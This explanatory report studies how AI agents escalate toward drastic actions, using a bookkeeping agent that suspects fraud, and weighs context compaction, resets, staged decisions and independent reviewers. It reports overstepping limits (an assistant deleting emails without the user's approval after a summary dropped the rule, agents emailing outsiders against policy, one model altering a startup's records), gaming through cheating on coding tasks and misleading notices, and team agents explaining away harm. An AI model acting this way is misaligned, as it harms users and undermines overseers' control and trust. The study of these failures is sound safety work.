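Three of the four models were better at resisting a wrong majority when they could see their own earlier answer. So an agent's attachment to its record can be useful. Suppose the bookkeeping agent has checked the consulting firm and found nothing wrong, and then reads three emails from employees who call the firm a fraud. With its earlier finding still in its context, it may be harder to persuade than a fresh agent.

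Saved notes can restore what a reset removed, but only if the agent reads them. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote itself a summary every day and never reread any of them. The wording of a brief matters more than that of saved notes because the successor always reads the brief.

Suppose the old agent writes, "Confirmed fraud: two payments to the consulting firm." A successor that takes "confirmed" at face value might assume that such statements are right 95% of the time. Before opening any files, it would then already be above the 90% confidence needed to justify a report to the police.

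Suppose the brief instead reads, "No invoice in the ledger for the $48,200 payment. Second payment to the same firm. Folder of scanned invoices not yet opened." The missing invoice doubles the odds of fraud from 1:19 to 2:19, as before. If a second payment is 1.5 times as likely from a fraudulent firm as from an innocent one, the odds become 3:19. A probability of about 14% justifies a line in the final report, and the successor can also see from the brief which folder to open next.

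A brief that lists documents can still be biased, because a suspicious agent may list only the incriminating ones. The successor may also continue in the wrong direction for other reasons, as several models did when they took over a drifted trading portfolio. Still, the successor can check a listed document without redoing the investigation, which it would have to do to check the word "confirmed".

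### Rules that disappear in a summary

A summary can turn a request for suggestions into an instruction to act. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to." After 100,000 tokens, the program compacted the transcript into a summary and prompted the agent to continue. In one session, the summary left out the instruction to wait and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten emails.

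An incident reported in February 2026 prompted this experiment. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, wrote that she had told her OpenClaw assistant to confirm before acting and then watched it rapidly deleting her inbox.

In the experiment's 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails without approval before compaction, but it did so in 30 sessions afterward. Only 25 of the summaries kept the user's condition. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%), so losing the condition probably explains most of the deletions. But the agent received the message to continue only after compaction, and some deletions might have followed that message anyway.

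When the researchers repeated the condition in that message, deletions fell to 13 sessions. Repeating a rule doesn't necessarily undo the effect of a summary that has redefined the task. The agent may also have taken "continue" as the permission it was waiting for.

Nobody seems to have measured how often agents take drastic actions with their full transcript and then after a reset. The inbox experiment comes closest, and its agent did more harm after losing its history. That agent wasn't suspicious of anyone, so the experiment can't show whether a reset would make a suspicious agent less likely to act drastically. The Atlas scenario gives some reason to doubt that it would, because that agent escalated despite its memory resets.

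*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine rules, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. Each agent read a rule, did some unrelated work, and then received a request that would break it. No agent broke the rule when it had the full transcript. After one compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, 30% of agents broke it, ranging from none with GLM-5.1 to 59% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Three other models checked whether 81 of the summaries still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 cases where the summary kept it and in 40% of the 63 cases where the summary left it out.

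Whether an agent broke a rule depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. On five of the rules, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 7% of the time when working from its own summaries and 53% of the time when working from DeepSeek's. A company could therefore make a thoroughly tested agent unsafe by switching to a cheaper summarizer.

Compaction raised violations of company policies, which no model would follow unless told to, by 50 percentage points among Chen's agents. Violations of general norms, such as not deleting a production database, rose by only 6 points, and models often follow these norms without being told. A ban on contacting outsiders about accounting irregularities is a company policy. Many people would approve of reporting fraud, so an agent that has forgotten the ban may have little reason to hold back.

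These summaries were deliberately short, which exaggerates the problem. With a 15-word limit, 28% of agents broke the rule, compared with 7% with a 300-word limit. But repeated compaction raised the violation rate, which reached 78% after four rounds.

More capable models on realistic tasks lose rules too. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9, and the thirtieth 2.7, even though the prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. A rule missing from one summary can't reappear in the next, so the losses add up. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

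The agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so losing a rule did not make them start. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead lead to the rule being lost, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary.

The same study found that in 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the users' requests for features but 37% of their instructions about what not to do or touch. If each summary had a 37% chance of losing a ban on contacting outsiders, the ban would have about a 10% chance of surviving five summaries (0.63⁵).

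In Chen's tests, violations fell to zero when the program restored the rule word for word after every compaction, and agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Putting the rule in the system prompt, which the program keeps anyway, worked just as well. When the user gives rules during the conversation, the program has to find them before it can restore them. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and maintain a list of these rules. The list retained more than 90% of them, while ordinary compaction retained 17%.

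### A fresh start is another chance to go wrong

Frequent resets keep any one transcript short, but each new agent has its own chance of overreacting. Suppose a fresh bookkeeping agent has a 2% chance of reading the ledger, jumping to a conclusion and contacting the police. If the developer resets it ten times during the task, the chance that at least one of the ten does so is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

If one uninterrupted agent would have contacted the police in 10% of episodes, the resets have increased the overall risk. To bring it below 10%, each fresh start would need a risk below about 1%.

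The 18% figure holds only if the fresh starts are independent, and they may not be. If the agent overreacts to 2% of companies every time and never to the others, ten resets leave the risk at 2%. The real risk is probably between 2% and 18%. In either case, a reset deletes a fresh agent's decision that the firm is innocent but can't undo a message already sent to the police.

After a reset, an agent may also be more likely to recover evidence of guilt than evidence of innocence. Suppose that at step 200 the agent finds a contract for a monthly retainer in an old email, and that such a contract is ten times as likely to exist if the firm is innocent. Its suspicion falls from 9.5% to about 1%. A reset agent will notice the missing invoice again when it reconciles the ledger, but it may never open that email. Facts that clear someone are often harder to find than facts that look suspicious,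 so an agent that keeps starting over could repeatedly find grounds for suspicion without finding the innocent explanation.

Clearing the context can also delete warnings. In the Anthropic incident where a model stopped because it recognized a real company's name, a reset just afterward would have deleted its reason for stopping. If the finance director remarks at step 120 that the firm is legitimate, a reset after that would delete the remark too.

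Resets also lead agents to repeat work. Anthropic lists added complexity, text and delay among the drawbacks of resets. An agent that doesn't know about an email sent before the reset may send the finance director the same warning again, and the director may mistake the two emails for separate findings. Compacting the transcript more often can also hurt performance on ordinary tasks. On a test of reproducing research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 when Salle and colleagues compacted its transcript at 260,000 tokens or more, and 0.38 when they did so at 160,000. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 showed no such drop, probably in part because most of their work was in files they could read again.

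Anthropic argues that irreversible decisions about what to keep in the context can cause failures, because it is hard to know what later steps will need. Its hosted agent service stores a complete log of each session outside the context, and an agent can reread the log from any point. Before the bookkeeping agent contacts the police, the program could use such a log to retrieve the original search from step 14 without the remarks that followed it.

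But giving the agent access to the log isn't enough. Salle and colleagues tried something similar by saving the full transcript to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where to find it. The agents did no better than with an ordinary summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent may also not look up how the suspicion began if its summary describes the fraud as confirmed, so the program would have to add the original evidence to the agent's context.

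## Splitting investigation, judgment and action into stages

After a reset, the same agent still collects the evidence, decides what it means and picks the response. A staged decision splits this work into separate steps, each with its own test for whether to continue. Companies used staged decisions to stop managers from continuing to fund failing projects long before AI agents, and researchers have tested which versions work with people.

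### What helps people drop a failing project

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of getting people to cut their losses. Three worked best: setting minimum targets in advance and changing policy if results fell short, judging people on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out, and making a bad outcome less threatening to them. Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, report that writing out the pros and cons of each option did not help in that study, and that telling people they would answer for the outcome of their first investment made them more committed to it.

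The result on judging the process may not be reliable, because two later experiments found no effect of either kind of accountability. The first followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible, and the second had more participants and stressed accountability more strongly than the original study.

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested five decision aids on senior executives who had launched a product that then failed. Bringing in a new decision maker to choose whether to stop or continue worked best, slightly ahead of a stopping rule that someone else had fixed in advance. Better information did little, and so did having the executives write their own stopping rule at launch. No aid completely removed the bias toward continuing.

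The failure of self-written rules doesn't fit well with Simonson and Staw's result, because their participants also set their own minimum targets. One reason may be that a self-written rule is easy to drop. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that some of the executives ignored the rule they had written. The program that runs an agent doesn't have to rely on the agent to follow a rule, because it can withhold the email tool until the agent meets a condition the operator chose.

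Biyalogorsky and colleagues also studied why a new decision maker helps. Their participants were business students and mid-level managers. Some decided whether to launch a product and were told their careers depended on it, while others only gave anonymous forecasts to a boss who made the decision. Judging by the figures two years later in the scenario, dropping the product was clearly the better choice, but 68 of the 130 people in the analysis kept it. People who had formed a favorable opinion early on escalated even if they hadn't made the launch decision. The researchers conclude that escalation comes from the early opinion rather than from responsibility for the decision, and recommend leaving the choice to someone with no prior beliefs about the project.

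The recommendation seems right, but the data don't rule out responsibility as a cause. The odds of keeping the product were about 2.3 times as high among those who had made the launch decision. Controlling for beliefs lowered this ratio only to 2.2, which was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). Because the estimate barely changed, the loss of significance doesn't show that the effect disappeared. The study may just have been too small to detect it.

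There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Dunegan studied a working organization and found conditional support for separating the first decision from later ones. The 2022 replication that FORRT lists with a mixed outcome also tested changing who is responsible.

The large reviews cover the causes of escalation more than its remedies. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of what drives escalation. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* cites a review of more than 160 studies as strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent money and time. In *When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do* (2018), an article for the University of Delaware, Sleesman describes a later review in which positivity drove escalation in settings from failing start-ups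 to Mount Everest. Sleesman advises people to weigh continuing against a specific alternative rather than against quitting.

Information may help more when it points to particular things to check. Pala and colleagues gave students bad news about a supermarket strategy they had backed, then asked how much of €1 million they would invest in it. Students with no decision aid allocated an average of €624,000, those with a list of important factors €489,000, and those with a diagram of how the factors affect each other €433,000. Only the diagram group differed significantly from the group with no aid, but the difference between the diagram and list groups was not significant.

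All these studies tested whether people give up on a failing investment. None of them tested whether people hold back from an accusation.

### NIS-Agent

NIS-Agent, the search agent that Zhang and colleagues built to counter inertia bias, applies the idea of a new decision maker to software. A manager plans the work and writes the answer, and a worker searches the web. At two points, the program uses context isolation, in which a separate model call makes the judgment and is given the evidence but not the agent's history.

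The first point comes after each search, when the program copies the task, query and results into a fresh prompt to check whether any result is worth opening. If none is, it rewrites the query and searches again. In a test on 50 questions, this filter reduced the average number of searches from 9.4 to 7.6. A filter inside the agent's own context reduced it only from 9.6 to 8.9.

The second point comes when the manager first reaches a tentative answer. A validator picks the relevant steps out of the manager's record, arranges them in a chain, and notes which earlier steps each one depends on. It then checks each inference separately. In a chain from a to b to c, it checks whether b follows from a and whether c follows from b.

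This would probably catch the bookkeeping agent if it concluded that an invoice didn't exist because it wasn't in the ledger, but not if it made a chain of sound inferences from a one-sided set of documents.

Using GPT-4o as the model, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system and measured its accuracy on the 165 public validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants.

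| Version | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 61.82% | 102 |
| Without the filter | 59.39% | 98 |
| Chain rebuilt, inferences not checked | 58.79% | 97 |
| Without the validator | 56.96% | 94 |

The filter thus accounts for four questions and the validator for eight. Each version attempted each question once, so chance could explain much of these gaps.

The results on competition mathematics are more convincing. Zhang and colleagues compared their validator with an ordinary one, averaging over five runs. With GPT-4.1, accuracy rose from 49.3% to 74.7% on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and from 35.3% to 68.7% on the 2025 problems. However, their validator hides the history and also breaks the check into small pieces, so we can't tell which change helped.

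Isolation sometimes made things worse. The filter sees only titles and snippets, so it occasionally rejected a page whose useful content lay further down. On a question about a figure deep in a company's annual report, the snippet showed only the title and date, so the filter skipped the report. The agent often recovered by finding the same evidence elsewhere. On the IBIS cases, GPT-4o correctly rejected 72% of the useless result lists when it worked as the filter, up from 4% when it judged its own search. But it also rejected 9% of the useful lists, up from none.

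The manager can also overrule the validator's objections, which it reads with its full history in context. This protects good answers from bad objections, but it means an agent about to accuse someone would make the final decision in the same context that produced its suspicion.

All these results measure accuracy rather than restraint. NIS-Agent's task was to answer questions, and it involved nobody the agent could report. When the stakes are high, Zhang and colleagues advise having a person check the cited evidence before acting on the agent's conclusions.

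### A staged procedure for the odd payment

The same approach could work for the bookkeeping agent at step 310, when it has found the second payment to the consulting firm. Experiments support the individual parts of the procedure, but nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on an agent close to accusing someone.

| Stage | Who does it | Test for going on |
|---|---|---|
| Collect documents | The original agent | It has checked every place on a fixed list, and each finding points to a document |
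| State rival explanations | The original agent | It has named at least one innocent explanation and looked for a document that would settle the matter |
| Judge the documents | A fresh model call | Its probability of fraud is above the threshold for at least one available step |
| Choose a step | The program, with a person approving anything drastic | No milder step would do the job |

The operator should write the fixed list before the task starts, since the agent's own list would reflect its suspicion. For a payment without an invoice, the list might include the ledger, the folder of scanned invoices, the contracts and the emails with the firm. If the agent hasn't opened the folder, the case goes no further, however sure the agent is.

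In the next stage, the agent writes down what else could explain the payments. Someone may have filed the invoices in the wrong place, or the firm may be on a monthly retainer. For each explanation, the agent must name a document that would count for or against it, such as a retainer contract. A suspicious agent may write weak innocent explanations, so the program should also ask the fresh reader to add its own.

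The fresh reader gets the documents and the list of explanations, but not the agent's notes, its stated confidence or the phrase "the fraud". GPT-5 was much better at spotting its own broken patches when shown them in a new conversation, which is some reason to expect sounder judgment even if the fresh reader is the same model as the agent.

The missing invoice and the second payment put the chance of fraud at about 14%, or odds of 3 to 19. Suppose the folder has no invoice either, and that this is three times as likely if the firm is fraudulent as if it is innocent. The odds become 9 to 19, or 32%. That is above the 9% threshold for a line in the final report and far below the 90% threshold for calling the police. The agent may also question the finance director if the operator has set the threshold for that at 20%. If the folder instead contains a retainer contract, which is ten times as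 likely if the firm is innocent, the chance of fraud falls to 1.6% and the agent closes the case.

A step can meet its threshold and still be more than the situation needs. If the next payment isn't due for a month, asking the director protects the money just as well as blocking the firm's account would, and leaves the agent with nothing to undo if it is wrong.

The program can also follow Sleesman's advice and change the question it gives the agent between stages. An agent asked "Should we drop this?" may defend its suspicion, so the program can instead ask "Should we write to the director now or search the contracts first?", which offers another course of action.

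The tests are useless if the agent can keep resubmitting the same case until it passes. If a reader has a 10% chance of approving a case it should reject, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one approval in five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. So the program should accept a resubmission only if it contains a new document.

### How much a second reader adds

Suppose a company runs the bookkeeping agent 1,000 times, and 50 of those episodes involve fraud. A single decider acts on 80% of the fraud cases and 10% of the innocent ones, so it makes 40 correct accusations and 95 false ones. Only about 30% of its accusations are right, even though it handles 90% of the innocent cases correctly.

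Suppose a second reader has to agree before anything happens. If it has the same error rates as the first decider and makes its mistakes independently, it confirms 80% of the 40 correct accusations and 10% of the 95 false ones. If it is instead swayed by the first decider's summary, it might confirm 95% of the correct accusations and 60% of the false ones.

| Arrangement | Real cases acted on | Innocent cases acted on | Share of accusations that are right | Real cases missed |
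|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decider | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 |
| Independent second reader | 32 | 9.5 | 77% | 18 |
| Second reader swayed by the summary | 38 | 57 | 40% | 12 |

The independent reader rejects nine in ten of the false accusations but loses eight more real cases. It is eight times as likely to agree with a true accusation as with a false one (80% against 10%), while the swayed reader is only about 1.6 times as likely (95% against 60%). The swayed reader looks better if one counts only missed frauds, because it agrees with most accusations, true or false.

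The 77% is probably too optimistic for two copies of the same model. An innocent firm with a strange name and messy paperwork may look guilty to both copies, even if the second never sees the first one's summary. If the second copy made exactly the same mistakes as the first, the share of accusations that are correct would stay at 30%. Using a different model as the second reader should help to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

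Some evidence suggests that an agent's account of itself can sway a reader this much. In the Mythos 5 incident, the automated monitor flagged many times as many actions when it could not see the model's reasoning. A developer can measure the effect by collecting innocent cases that the first decider flagged and showing them to the second reader with and without the summary. If the second reader confirms 10% of them without the summary and 60% with it, the developer should remove the summary.

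Even 77% is too low for a police report that needs 90%. A third independent reader with the same error rates would raise the figure to 96%, but the company would then act on only about 26 of the 50 real frauds. One reader is accurate enough for a line in the final report, so the number of readers should depend on the step. If the second reader rejects a real case, the program can still mention it in the final report, where someone may look into it.

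### When everyone leaves the check to someone else

Adding reviewers can also make each of them less careful. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favor.

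The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with the two other models.

Requiring each programmer to get a reviewer's approval did not reliably close the gap, whether dedicated reviewers, the other programmers or the manager did the reviews. Telling the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system did not reliably close it either. A group chat helped somewhat with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked well with three of the five models and unevenly with the other two. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written statement of the safety requirements.

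Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and when they did notice missed patients, they more often explained the problem away or left it to someone else. The gap was only 4 points among runs that matched on whether anyone tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

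That comparison may overstate the role of responsibility because the model that labeled these behaviors had access to the outcome of each run. The researchers told it not to reason backward from the result and to quote evidence for each label, but it may still have applied neglect labels more readily to the bad runs. In a second task, building a news recommender, these behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

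Agents in the sepsis task let harm through by doing too little, but the same neglect could also lead the bookkeeping agent to do too much, such as making a false accusation. The fresh reader might assume that the agent has searched for a contract, and the person who approves the police report might assume that the reader has checked. Discussion between the stages does not replace a real check. Barkett and colleagues reported that agents deciding as peers nearly always escalated, though their figures are inconsistent.

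Someone should be responsible for making sure the agent doesn't accuse an innocent firm. Srinivasan and colleagues gave their safety lead the power to change anything, which makes sense for fixing software. In an investigation, it would be safer to let the lead stop a report but not send one, because a lead that can act freely could also overreact. The study covered only Claude models, and none of its tasks involved an accusation.

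### Whether approved steps build commitment

A staged procedure could also cause the escalation it is meant to prevent. The bookkeeping agent passes several tests before it reaches the last stage, and each pass may make the next step look more justified.

*Stage-Gate Escalation* examines how projects escalated at Sony Ericsson, a former mobile phone maker, even though the company funded them through a series of approvals meant to keep early commitment small. Early on, there was too little information to show that a business case was wrong. Later, when the information was easier to get, people were focused on finishing and did not update the case. When they did revise a case downward, the revision drew attention from the rest of the organization, which seemed to make cancellation less likely. The pattern also appeared in data from a second company.

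The first of these problems applies most directly to an agent. At step 14, the bookkeeping agent has no documents that could rule out fraud, so if the only test is whether fraud is still possible, the suspicion will always pass. The first stage should therefore check where the agent has looked, not how suspicious the payment seems. The later problems depend partly on careers and reputations, which an agent doesn't have, though its training to complete tasks might produce a similar focus on finishing.

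Small steps can also lead to escalation. *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment* mentions earlier studies in which a small first investment was enough to make people escalate. GPT-5.5 may be an example among agents, since it sent the misleading notices before it altered the startup's records.

An approval can mislead the fresh reader even if nobody feels committed. An agent passes the first stage by checking the places on the list, which it can do just as easily when the firm is innocent, so the approval is no evidence of guilt. But if the reader treats each of two approvals as doubling the odds of fraud, a 14% chance becomes 39%, which is enough to justify a question to the finance director when the documents alone would not be.

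The program can prevent this by keeping the approvals out of the reader's context. It can also close each case unless the documents justify the next step, so that nobody has to argue for dropping it. Earlier actions are harder to hide. Once the agent has written to the finance director, for example, the director's reply belongs among the documents, and the reader can tell from it that someone was already suspicious enough to ask.
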